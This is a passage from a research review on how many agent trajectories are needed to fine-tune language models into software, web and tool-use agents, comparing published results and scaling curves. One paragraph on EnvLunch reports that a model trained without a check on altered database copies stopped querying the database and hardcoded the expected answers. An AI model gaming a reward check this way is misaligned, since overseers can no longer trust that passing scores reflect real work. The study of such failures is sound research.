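| Chen and colleagues, HotpotQA | Llama-2-7B | 500 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 500 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| Pan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 491 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| Pan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| He and colleagues, WindowsAgentArena-V2 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 312, human only | 14.9 | 17.2 |
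| He and colleagues, WindowsAgentArena-V2 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 312, expanded by Claude | 14.9 | 36.0 |
| He and colleagues, WindowsAgentArena-V2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 312, expanded by Claude | 5.0 | 6.4 |

In the FireAct experiment, GPT-3.5 scored about 35 with 100 trajectories and gained little after 200. The Llama models could not learn the format from 100 or 200 trajectories, and began to produce useful scores only with 500. Llama-2-13B, a weaker model than GPT-3.5, needed 1,000 to roughly match the score GPT-3.5 reached with 100.

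A later test of the same recipe was less encouraging. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) fine-tuned two models on 512 trajectories and compared them with the same models prompted with a few examples. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT improved slightly, from 32.0 to 33.8, but LLaMA2-70B fell from 32.4 to 30.0, which suggests that 500 trajectories don't guarantee improvement even on a fairly simple task. The trajectories came from ChatGPT, a weaker teacher than GPT-4, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

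In the SWE-Gym experiment, nearly 500 trajectories roughly tripled the larger model's score and multiplied the smaller one's by six. Pan and colleagues also tested the models in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed series of stages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, the untrained 32B model solved 3 per cent in OpenHands and 19 per cent in Moatless Tools. Training on the 491 trajectories raised its OpenHands score to 15.3 per cent, so changing the scaffold helped more than training. For the 7B model, changing the scaffold raised the score from 1 per cent to 7, and training on the trajectories instead raised it to 10. The models must have had much of the ability to fix these issues from the start, but OpenHands gave them too little help in using it.

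The team also tried to improve the trained 32B model with its own successful trajectories. They added 868 of these to the 491 and retrained the original model on the combined set, but its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3 to 8.7 per cent. GLM-4.6 gained from much the same procedure in *daVinci-Agency*, so the procedure probably works better when the model is already good, though the two teams also filtered their data differently. In the original training, the 32B model's score was still rising at 491 trajectories, and *SWE-smith* (2025) later trained the same model to 40.2 per cent with about 5,000.

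PC Agent-E is weaker evidence for small datasets than it first appears, because most of its improvement came from augmentation. He and colleagues stress that the model overtook Claude 3.7 Sonnet "with just 312 augmented trajectories". For each step a person had taken, they asked Claude for nine other reasonable actions and the reasoning behind each, which produced 27,000 training samples. Without these added actions, the 312 human trajectories raised the score by only 2.3 points, or about three tasks out of 141, even after Claude had filled in the reasoning missing from the recordings. Both datasets contain 312 trajectories, but the augmented one had ten times as many actions and raised the score about nine times as much.

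The team also read 50 tasks that the trained model completed and the original had failed. The trained model planned better and was more likely to notice its mistakes, but it was not noticeably better at clicking in the right place and did not know more about the software. He and colleagues found the 7B model weak in both of those areas, which may be why it gained so little from the same data. Nine in ten of the human recordings had no more than 15 steps, and when the team allowed the trained model 50 steps instead of 30, its score dropped from 36.0 to 31.4. It often failed to notice that it had finished, so it carried on and undid its own work.

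### Practice without demonstrations

In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to use less of a different kind of data, the tasks with human-checked answers that agentic reinforcement learning usually relies on. They added a warm-up stage that needs no such tasks. A program runs a random sequence of database operations and records the result. The model sees the database and the result, but not the sequence, and has several turns to explore and find operations that would produce that result.

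The model could print the result it has been shown instead of computing it. The program therefore runs the model's answer on altered copies of the database, where the correct result is different, and rewards the answer only if it is right on those too. When the team left out the copies, the model stopped querying the database and hardcoded the expected values.

After warming up two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,600 such tasks, the team trained them on ordinary data-analysis tasks with checked answers, and did the same with copies that had skipped the warm-up. With the smallest amount of labelled data, usually 16 tasks, the warmed-up models did far better. The copies needed 8 to 32 times as many labelled tasks to catch up, with a median of 16 times, and on one of the six benchmarks they never did. The warm-up also helped with tasks that didn't involve databases, although less reliably.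 On AppWorld, the 9B model gained 5.7 points on average and the 4B model only 0.4.

A model can learn a new kind of agent task from 16 labelled examples, but it learned from far more than 16 trajectories. During the warm-up it attempted each of the 1,600 tasks eight times, producing 12,800 trajectories. It also started as a finished Qwen3.5 model. Liu and colleagues tested whether imitation would have worked as well by fine-tuning the original models on their successful attempts at the warm-up tasks. This version scored about 5 points lower than the one with no warm-up, so the benefit came from practice with rewards.

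### What a small dataset changes

In these experiments, a small dataset redirects skill the model already has. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the 7B model got stuck repeating itself on 21 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, down from 40 per cent. PC Agent-E learned to plan and check its work, while its knowledge of the software stayed about the same. LIMI got better at working in SII CLI. A few hundred examples can plausibly teach such changes in how a model uses what it knows. Where the underlying skill was weak, as in the 7B version of PC Agent-E, the same data achieved little. *MidTool* similarly attributes strong agentic behaviour in current models to a good pretrained base and large-scale mid-training as well as post-training.

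This explanation could hold even when the starting score is very low. The base model Qwen3-30B, for instance, solved about three times as many issues with eight attempts as with one. Training that only made its successful attempts more frequent could triple its single-attempt score without teaching it to solve anything new. It is unclear whether this happened in the SWE-Gym experiment, because Pan and colleagues report repeated attempts only for the trained model.

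LIMI's AgencyBench result is harder to explain. GLM-4.5 completed 47.4 per cent of the tasks in three rounds with feedback, whereas LIMI met 71.7 per cent of the requirements on its first turn. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that GLM-4.5 could not have closed it just by trying again. Either the 78 trajectories taught the model something new about such tasks, or they brought out an ability that three rounds of feedback could not. Tests on new tasks in the same scaffold would help show which explanation is right.

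The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to build an agent. A company that runs its agent in a single scaffold, on a single kind of work, would welcome a 28-point gain there and might not care that the gain elsewhere was 1 point. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator either, because 78 trajectories could be enough to move a model past a capability threshold it had nearly reached.

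None of these experiments shows a hundred trajectories turning a model with no earlier agent training into an agent. The Llama-2 models probably come closest to having none, since they date from 2023, before developers routinely trained on agent data. A hundred trajectories did not teach them the format, and after 500 the smallest of them answered about a quarter of its questions correctly, with search as its only tool. A model trained today without agent data would probably learn more easily, since the one that Qin and colleagues trained themselves had learned the format before it was trained on any trajectories.

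## How does skill grow as trajectories are added?

Most small-data experiments trained a model on one dataset of one size. A few teams have trained the same model on larger and larger sets and tested it after each. They generally find that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of trajectories, so early trajectories raise it much more than late ones. How much more depends on how the score changes over the first few hundred trajectories, and almost nobody has published measurements in that range.

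### Equal gains from each doubling

When skill grows logarithmically, each doubling of the dataset adds the same number of points to the score. The score is then a + b × log₂(n), where n is the number of trajectories, a is the score with a single trajectory and b is the gain per doubling.

Suppose a is 5 per cent and b is 2 points per doubling. Going from one trajectory to 1,000 takes ten doublings, which add 20 points. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 takes another 5.6, which add 11. The first 1,000 trajectories therefore account for 64 per cent of the gain, and the other 49,000 for 36 per cent.

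This assumes that the model starts learning with the first trajectory, but the Llama-2 models in FireAct could not even pick up the format from 100 or 200. If the first hundred trajectories add nothing and every doubling after that adds 2 points, the first thousand give only 37 per cent of the gain from 50,000. Whether a thousand trajectories give most of the benefit therefore depends on how many the model needs before it starts to improve.

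### The first thousand

In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report the most useful figures for small datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on trajectories that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, had produced in OpenHands. They excluded attempts that ran out of steps but did not check whether the rest had fixed the issue. The model solved 1.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, 13.0 per cent after training on 574 trajectories and 22.8 per cent after training on 16,639. About 3 per cent of the data produced 53 per cent of the gain, and each further doubling of the data added 2.0 points on average.

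Extending that line backwards gives a score of about 8 per cent at 100 trajectories, with growth starting at about a dozen. This is extrapolation, and another curve would fit as well. Wang and colleagues also describe the trend as nearly straight when both axes are logarithmic. On that curve, each doubling of the number of trajectories would multiply the score by about 1.12, and the score at 100 would be nearly 10 per cent. Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym experiment at least supports the score at 574 trajectories, because the same 7B model reached 10.6 per cent with 491 trajectories from different teachers.

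Wang and colleagues also trained the model on successful trajectories alone. It scored 16.2 per cent with 1,000 of these, 18.0 with 2,000 and 21.2 with 2,300. The score rose more with the last 300 trajectories than with the 1,000 before them, probably by luck. On a test of 500 tasks, a score near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a curve drawn through single scores can easily bend in the wrong place.

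### Thousands and tens of thousands

In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on 8,209 trajectories, each ending in a fix that passed the tests. The model's score rose roughly logarithmically with the number of trajectories, from 6.4 to 38.0 per cent, and showed no sign of levelling off.

Zeng and colleagues also report that their model needed 2,000, 6,000 and 8,000 trajectories to overtake three rival models. The rivals' published scores would not be reliable points on the curve, because Zeng and colleagues tested the rivals themselves and got different results. Their model's reported lead of 6.8 points over the *SWE-smith* model implies a score of 31.2 for that model, compared with 40.2 in the original publication.

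*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score from this starting model. Increasing the training data from zero to 60,000 samples raised the score from 6.2 to 57.8 per cent, though it flattened after about 48,000. The model also came to need about 94 steps per attempt instead of 115.

The 60,000 samples may not be 60,000 different trajectories. Song and colleagues had 12,567 trajectories after filtering and trained for five epochs (passes through the data), which comes to about 63,000 samples. If this is how they counted, the curve flattened during the fourth pass over the same trajectories, so it is poor evidence about the effect of 48,000 different ones. Counting repeats is not unusual. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on up to 3,000 entries from only 1,422 verified trajectories, and notes that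 the entries include repeats.

The same problem affects the logarithmic fits that Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report for two Qwen2.5 base models, each tested in two scaffolds. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of training steps ranges from 0.88 to 0.97, so a straight line accounts for between 78 and 94 per cent of the variation. But *daVinci-Env* measures training in steps of 128 examples each, and its full dataset has about 13,000 trajectories, so one pass takes about a hundred steps. The earliest checkpoint it mentions is at step 199, by which point a run on the full dataset would have gone through every trajectory almost twice.

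The fits are therefore evidence about prolonged training on a large set. Fu and colleagues found no levelling off under those conditions, and in SWE-agent the finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4 per cent and the 72-billion-parameter model 66.0 per cent. They also conclude that larger models benefit more from additional data, but their figures hardly support this. The larger model's lead grew from 3.1 to 3.6 points in SWE-agent and stayed at 5.2 in OpenHands.

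*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) covers the widest range of dataset sizes, using trajectories in which the agent reads and edits code but never runs it. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 per cent with 4,000 samples and 49.1 per cent with 150,000. Thirty-seven times as much data added 7 points, an average of 1.3 points per doubling.

### New tasks or more attempts at old ones

A team can enlarge its dataset by finding new tasks or by recording more attempts at the tasks it has. New tasks usually take more work, since each software issue needs a working copy of the project and tests that can check a fix. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Klear-AgentForge*. They trained models on datasets with one trajectory per problem and on datasets that could include several. At equal dataset sizes, the models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

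The Kuaishou team had 12,000 problems, so the comparison cannot go beyond 12,000 trajectories. The team then added repeated attempts, up to about 66,000 examples, and saw steady gains. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 38.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 8.0 per cent for Qwen's own release of the same size.

All of this training and testing used software issues from Python projects. For an agent that also has to shop, search and operate a computer, more attempts at the same problems would probably help less than new problems.

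### Skill on unfamiliar tasks

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTBANK*, studied how well training carries over to other kinds of work. They collected 51,287 short trajectories, averaging 3.9 turns, from 16 tasks, including maths problems, web shopping and simulated housework. They fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models on these trajectories and tested them on five tasks that were not in the training set.

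Models trained on 1,000 trajectories did markedly worse on the new tasks than models trained on more than 50,000. The gains were tapering off by the larger size, especially for the 13-billion-parameter model. This is early evidence against relying on very small datasets, but it also fits logarithmic growth. In the worked example, more than a third of the gain comes after the first thousand trajectories.

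The scores behind that comparison appear only in a graph, but the paper's tables allow a rough check. The untrained 7B model averaged 5.5 on the new tasks, and the version trained on the full dataset averaged 29.5. AgentLM, which an earlier team trained from the same model on 1,866 trajectories, averaged 21.9. Fewer than 2,000 trajectories therefore appear to have produced 68 per cent of the full dataset's gain.

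Some of that gain, however, did not come from trajectories. Four-fifths of AgentLM's training data was general instructions and answers. Vicuna, a model of the same size fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, averaged 14.6. At 13 billion parameters, Vicuna beat AgentLM by 25.6 to 23.3, while the model trained on the full *AGENTBANK* dataset scored 35.5. For the larger model, training on a couple of thousand trajectories apparently helped with unfamiliar tasks little more than training on conversations would have.

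The reasoning in the trajectories also mattered much more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. When Song and colleagues removed the reasoning that precedes each action in *AGENTBANK*, the 7B model's average dropped from 29.5 to 22.8 on unfamiliar tasks but by less than half a point on familiar ones.

### How much of the gain comes early?

The table shows the scores at low trajectory counts, with the share of each experiment's total gain in brackets. *Skywork-SWE*, *SWE-Master* and *Klear-AgentForge* give intermediate scores only as points on graphs, so those cells are blank. The GPT-3.5 row comes from the FireAct experiment.

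| Experiment | Before | About 100 | About 500 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 31.4 | About 35 (46%) | 39.2 (100%) | – | 39.2 at 500 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B, all finished attempts | 1.8 | – | 13.0 at 574 (53%) | – | 22.8 at 16,639 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B, correct attempts only | 1.8 | – | – | 16.2 at 1,000 (74%) | 21.2 at 2,300 |
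| Zeng and colleagues, 32B | 6.4 | – | – | – | 38.0 at 8,209 |
| Song and colleagues, *SWE-Master*, 32B | 6.2 | – | – | – | 57.8 at 60,000 samples |
| *Klear-AgentForge*, 8B | 8.0 | – | – | – | 38.2 at about 66,000 |
| Song and colleagues, *AGENTBANK*, 7B, new tasks | 5.5 | – | – | 21.9 at 1,866 (68%) | 29.5 at 51,287 |

Two of the "before" scores are imperfect baselines. The 8.0 for *Klear-AgentForge* is for Qwen's released model, but the Kuaishou team started from the base model. The 6.2 for *SWE-Master* is listed under OpenHands, but the trained model ran in R2E-Gym, a lighter scaffold adapted from OpenHands.

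The percentages also depend on where each team stopped adding trajectories. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 correct trajectories supplied 74 per cent of the gain partly because they had only 2,300 in total. A better dataset published later can reduce the share credited to the same early trajectories. This is easy to see with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which five teams have trained on software trajectories.

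| Dataset | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 491 | 20.6 | OpenHands |
| *SWE-smith* | About 5,000 | 40.2 | SWE-agent |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8,209 | 38.0 | OpenHands |
| Song and colleagues, *SWE-Master* | 12,567 | 57.8 | R2E-Gym |
| Wang and colleagues | About 17,000 | 34.0 | OpenHands |

The model solved 6 or 7 per cent of issues before training, and training on Pan and colleagues' 491 trajectories added 13.6 percentage points. That is 44 per cent of the possible gain if the most this model can reach is Zeng and colleagues' 38.0 per cent, but 27 per cent if the limit is 57.8 per cent.

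Early gains take little data on either count. Fewer than 500 trajectories took this model past 20 per cent, but only one of the five datasets took it past 50, and that one had more than 12,000. The search for the smallest sufficient dataset would therefore be quite different with a capability threshold of 20 per cent than with one of 50. LIMI's 78 trajectories do not contradict this, because GLM-4.5 had already been through the resource-intensive part of its agent training.

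### What the students copied, and what they already knew

The largest dataset in the second table produced the second-lowest score, so dataset size alone doesn't determine the result. The teacher model is a likely reason. DeepSeek-V3, which generated Wang and colleagues' trajectories, scores 32.4 per cent in OpenHands according to Zeng and colleagues' table, and its 32B student reached 34.0 per cent. Song and colleagues' *SWE-Master* used MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, whose immediate successors solve more than 65 per cent of the issues in OpenHands. Test conditions also differ, since Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 steps and Song and colleagues allowed 150.

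If student models learn mainly by copying, a student's score may level off as trajectories are added because it already performs nearly as well as its teacher. A stronger teacher could then raise scores at every dataset size, so the same student model would need fewer trajectories to reach a given score.

The trajectory counts also leave out most of the teacher's work. The success rates that Zeng and colleagues report imply about 70,000 attempts, of which 8,447 succeeded. For *SWE-Master*, Song and colleagues started with about 53,000 successful trajectories and kept fewer than a quarter. Fu and colleagues spent $1.47 million to get about 13,000 trajectories, or about $113 each, although most of the money paid for 45,320 software environments that others can reuse. A developer who already has good trajectories avoids this work and expense, and can copy 500 of them for almost nothing.

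The "before" scores in these experiments may come from models that had already been trained on some agent trajectories. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct already solved 22.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified before the team trained it, and 64.0 per cent afterwards. Fu and colleagues did start from base models but do not report how those models performed as agents before training.

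The starting model can also make a large dataset useless. The Kuaishou team gave the same fine-tuning data to a version of Qwen3-8B that had been trained to reason at length, and the model's scores fell to almost zero on nearly every benchmark. It wrote so much reasoning before each tool call that it reached its length limit before finishing the task.

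## Why do some small datasets teach more than much larger ones?

Two datasets with the same number of trajectories can have very different effects on the same model. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, built 95 datasets of 10,000 trajectories each and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on every one. The best copy solved 32 per cent of a 100-issue sample from SWE-bench Verified. The worst solved none, although Qwen3-8B had solved 5 per cent before training.

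### Ninety-five datasets of the same size

The same teacher, GLM-4.7, produced all the trajectories in the same scaffold, so the datasets differed only in their tasks. These included software issues, computer-help questions, programming contests, maths problems and puzzles. The table shows a few of them, with scores in per cent.

| Source of the tasks | SWE-bench Verified sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
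|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| SWE-smith (synthetic software issues) | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Super User (computer-help questions) | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| Tezos forum (cryptocurrency questions) | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| Programming contests | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| AgentTuning (operating-system tasks) | 0.0 | 0.4 |

About a fifth of the datasets lowered the model's SWE-bench Verified score, though some of these drops are small enough to be chance. All 95 raised its score on another set of 100 terminal tasks, where it had started at 1.3 per cent. The best dataset also depends on the test. Synthetic software issues helped most with SWE-bench Verified, but questions people posted on a computer-help site helped most with Terminal-Bench.

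Five of the eight lowest-ranked sources came from AgentTuning, the project that produced AgentLM. GLM-4.7 generated new trajectories for these tasks, so the low rankings can't be due to the weaker teacher models of a few years ago. The tasks themselves must have been of little use for training this model, at least as measured by these tests.

The winner's score was also slightly inflated by chance, as the best of 95 noisy scores usually is. When the team trained on SWE-smith tasks alone for a later comparison, the model scored 30.7 per cent on the SWE-bench sample and 4.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench, about 2 points lower on each than in the ranking. The ranking also applies only to imitation. One set of programming exercises ranked 85th but was the best of eight task sets when the team used reinforcement learning.

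### Teachers, length and repetition

A stronger teacher can produce worse training trajectories. Raoof and colleagues gave the same tasks to five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of them on their benchmarks, but the student model trained on its trajectories did worst on all three tests. On the SWE-bench sample, that student solved 21.7 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for Kimi K2.5's student.

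This may be an exception. Kimi K2.5, for instance, is a stronger model than GLM-4.7, and its student beat GLM-4.7's by 5 points on the SWE-bench sample. The team does not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex taught so badly. One possible reason is that OpenAI does not release its models' full reasoning, which would have left the student with less to copy. In the *AGENTBANK* experiment, removing the reasoning from the trajectories made the student much less skilled at unfamiliar tasks.

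Longer trajectories taught more than short ones, even when the total amount of text was the same. The team built two training sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 trajectories of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 trajectories chosen at random. The model trained on the longer trajectories had a third fewer examples, but it scored 24.7 per cent on the SWE-bench sample, against 19.3 for the other model, and 10.9 on Terminal-Bench, against 7.1. A task that takes only two or three turns gives a model little chance to see how an agent recovers from a mistake.

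The team then enlarged its best dataset of 10,000 trajectories by recording more attempts at the same tasks. This stopped helping at about 32,000 trajectories. With 100,000, the SWE-bench score was 3 points higher and the Terminal-Bench score 2 points lower, both within the margin of error. *Klear-AgentForge* found that repeated attempts kept helping up to about 66,000 examples, so the limit seems to vary.

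Rewording old tasks helped much more than attempting them again, which is odd. The Tezos forum had supplied only 997 questions, and the team used a language model to turn them into more than 21,000 versions without adding new problems. With these included, going from 32,000 trajectories to 100,000 added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The team also gave more attempts to tasks that a small GPT-5 model had answered at greater length, so the new wordings may not account for the whole gain.

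Adding more sources did not reliably help. With 100,000 trajectories, a mixture of the top eight sources scored 49.0 per cent on the SWE-bench sample, compared with 40.3 per cent for the top 16. The larger mixture was more varied, but the sources it added had already ranked lower.

Together, these choices make a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.3 per cent on the SWE-bench sample after training on 10,000 trajectories from the final recipe, compared with 9.3 per cent after training on the same number from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-Corpus. Qwen3-32B averaged 3.9 points higher across seven benchmarks when trained on the team's 100,000 trajectories than when trained on NVIDIA's full 264,000, though the NVIDIA version did much better on one of them, a test of working with medical records.

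### Which properties of the data matter?

The 95 sources differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one beats another. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) generated their own tasks with a system called SynthAPI so that they could change one property at a time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 64 imitation apps for activities such as shopping, music and personal finance. Each app has a database and typically about 144 functions that an agent can call. Gemini then wrote short instructions for each app, like those a user might give an assistant. For every instruction, it also wrote a starting database, a program that does the job and another that checks whether the job is done. The system discarded any task whose check passed before the job was done or failed afterward.

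GLM-5.2 then attempted each task up to four times, and the team kept only the first success, so each task in the training data has exactly one trajectory. The team selected many different subsets of these 458,752 tasks and used them to train 849 models, each starting from a Qwen3.5 model with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters.

The subsets varied in four ways:

- **A** is the number of apps, from 8 to 64.
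- **T** is the number of tasks per app, from 8 to 1,024.
- **S** is the number of starting databases per task. With S = 4, the model sees the same instruction four times, each time with different records to search through.
- **D** is the amount of distracting data. With D = 1, a database holds little beyond what the task requires, and higher values add batches of plausible but irrelevant records.

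The number of trajectories, N, is A × T × S. Distracting data makes the tasks harder without changing their number.

To compare models of different sizes, Szot and colleagues converted the results to a scale on which 0 is a model's score before training and 1 is the best score that any of the trained models reached. They averaged this over AppWorld and a set of new SynthAPI apps that none of the models had trained on. They then fitted a formula for the predicted score, P:

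P = σ(c₀ + c₁ × log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ × log₂ T)^ν

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The team fitted the constants c₀, c₁, b₀, b₁ and ν separately for each model size. The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the number of apps, the number of databases per task and the amount of distracting data. The second factor describes how close the model gets to that ceiling and depends only on the number of tasks per app. Once a model has practised enough in each app, more tasks in the same apps add almost nothing.

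The formula also explains why the best dataset changes with size. The table gives the formula's predictions for the 9-billion-parameter model, calculated from the published constants with one database per task and D = 2.

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Training on eight apps gave the best scores with 64 to 512 tasks, and training on 64 apps was clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. At 64 tasks, though, eight apps was the only setting tested, because the team never trained on fewer than eight tasks per app. Splitting 512 tasks across 64 apps leaves only eight per app, which is too few to learn any of them well. With 4,096 tasks, the model trained on eight apps is already near its ceiling, and the model trained on 64 has a higher one. Similarly, one database per task worked best up to about 512 examples, and four worked best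 beyond 4,096.

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the three quarters of the runs that used the least computation, then predicted the scores of the rest, some of which used up to 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.0285 on average. A formula that used only the number of trajectories was off by 0.1706, six times as much, and using the number of tokens instead did not fix this. Such a formula was certain to predict poorly because the team had deliberately varied everything else, but a regulator who knew only a dataset's size would have the same problem.

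The formula may not apply as well to other data. It treats doubling the apps, the databases or the distracting data as equivalent, which is convenient but unlikely to be exactly true. Szot and colleagues also warn that they validated it on only one data pipeline. They found a similar shift from narrow to broad data as the number of tasks grew in SimSAT, another synthetic dataset, where fewer apps generally worked better up to 512 tasks but 32 apps overtook 16 at 1,024.

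The team also compared two datasets of 32,768 trajectories each. The narrower one covered 32 apps with 1,024 tasks per app. The broader one covered 64 apps with 128 tasks per app, four databases per task and more distracting data. On AppWorld's harder set of tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.7 per cent before training, 38.4 after training on the narrower dataset and 45.0 after training on the broader one. But on the standard set, the narrower dataset lowered the model's score from 47.5 to 39.3 per cent, while the broader one left it almost unchanged at 47.0.

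Nemotron-Agentic, a much larger public dataset from NVIDIA, did worse. It has about 335,000 trajectories in which a language model made up the tools' responses. Szot and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on all of it and tested them on four benchmarks. In five of the eight cases, the model scored lower than before training. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 27.3 to 15.9 per cent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

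They blame how simple and short NVIDIA's trajectories are. But they also ran every benchmark through SynthAPI's own interface, in which the agent writes Python code and looks up each tool before calling it. SynthAPI's training data uses this interface, while NVIDIA's presumably does not. LIMI similarly benefited from a familiar scaffold.

The same data can also improve one model much more than another. Four epochs of training on the entire SynthAPI dataset raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 14.7 to 66.4 per cent on AppWorld's harder tasks, and the 27-billion-parameter model from 61.5 to 81.5 per cent. The small model gained more than twice as much, yet it ended only 5 points above where the large one had started. If a rule set the capability threshold at 60 per cent, the large model would exceed it without any of this data, while the small one was still well below it after training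 on 32,768 trajectories.

### Have the models learned the skill or the names of the tools?

A model may score higher without understanding its tools better. It could instead have memorised which words to write in which situation, and a test that uses the same tools as the training data cannot distinguish the two. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation by changing only the names of the tools.

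They rewrote 16 environments from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym. One version replaces each action's name with a synonym, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless labels such as "z2". The tasks are the same, and the instructions still describe what every action does. If the model uses an old name, the environment rejects it and may supply the new one.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on AgentGym's trajectories and tested them before and after. The table shows scores for one of them, Qwen3-8B, in four of the environments. The last two columns show scores averaged over the two renamed versions.

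| Environment | Old names, before training | Old names, after | New names, before | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.8 | 86.4 | 13.9 | 82.6 |
| SciWorld (school science experiments) | 60.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| Wordle (word guessing) | 88.0 | 20.0 | 92.0 | 8.0 |

In WebShop, the model kept almost all of its improvement under the new names, so it had evidently learned something about shopping. In SciWorld, a gain of 26 points shrank to 10. In ALFWorld, a gain of 5 points became a loss of more than 12, so the training had made the model worse at the same chores under different names.

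The problem in Wordle was different, because training made the model play much worse even with the old names. Its score in a maze game also dropped, from 80 to 16. Each game has only 25 test tasks, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Gu and colleagues do not discuss these drops. Qwen3 had already learned to reason at length, and training it to imitate agents that reason more briefly may have undone some of that.

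In the logs, the trained models fail by using old action names. Qwen3-8B almost never did this before training, but afterward it did so about four times per task in the SciWorld version with synonyms and nearly seven times in the version with labels. In one WebShop example, a trained model wrote "click", received a message telling it to use "press", and wrote "click" again.

The team also measured how strongly a model prefers the old names when both old and new ones work. For each task, they counted the uses of each, added one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, and divided the old count by the new one. The geometric mean of these ratios is the model's "interface reliance", and a value of 1 means no preference. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B's interface reliance rose from 0.53 before training to 2.65 after, and the smaller Gemma3-4B's rose from 0.88 to 7.69.

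The most dramatic result in the study is harder to interpret, because something other than memorised names may have caused it. The middle-sized AgentLM model scored 61.2 in AgentBench's version of WebShop, which has only two actions, "search" and "click". With new names for those actions, it scored 4.4 and 3.1. But its interface reliance there was 1.00, meaning it had no preference for the old names when it could use either. GPT-5-mini, which the team had not trained, also fell from 36.2 to 1.25 in this environment when the actions had meaningless labels.

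Models tended to lose less performance from renamed actions in environments with few actions and plenty of training data. Gu and colleagues argue that a model learns what its tools mean when it sees a few of them often, but relies on memorised phrases when it has to learn many from limited data. SciWorld has 26 action names and ALFWorld has 13, whereas a database environment where performance held up well has one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because renaming also changes less when there are fewer names. But the explanation fits the SynthAPI results, where a small number of tasks taught more when they covered fewer apps.

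More training does not reliably close the gap between performance with the old names and the new ones. Over eight epochs on AgentBench's database tasks, Qwen3-8B at first got worse with the new names while improving with the old ones, then recovered. In SciWorld, the gap remained at the end of training.

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same weakness by rewording the actions in ALFWorld. They trained a Llama 3 model on Agent-FLAN, a dataset that includes ALFWorld trajectories. The model completed 67.2 per cent of the original tasks, but on five versions with reworded or reordered action descriptions it completed between 1.5 and 52.2 per cent, an average of 30.9. (The published average of 36.9 includes the original version.) Meta's own instruction-following version of the model completed only 21 per cent on the same five, so some of the skill was real.

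The Agent-FLAN model completed 1.1 per cent of the tasks in SciWorld, which was not in its training data. In one attempt, it tried to find a drawer and a countertop, which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld.

Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on mistakes and their corrections. They had GPT-4o invent a wide range of settings and act out a task in each as a role-playing game, playing both the player and the game master. Each trajectory had to include at least two errors that the player then corrected. A Llama 3 model trained on these trajectories completed 44.8 per cent of the original ALFWorld tasks and an average of 49.3 per cent of the reworded ones. It scored well below the Agent-FLAN model on the original tasks but well above it on the reworded ones.

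Training on corrections seems to have made the model's skill less brittle, but it was still not a strong agent. It completed 14.4 per cent of the SciWorld tasks and 10 per cent of a set of text adventure games, and it did worse than Meta's version of the model on a test of following instructions in a grid world.

### What can a model learn from failure?

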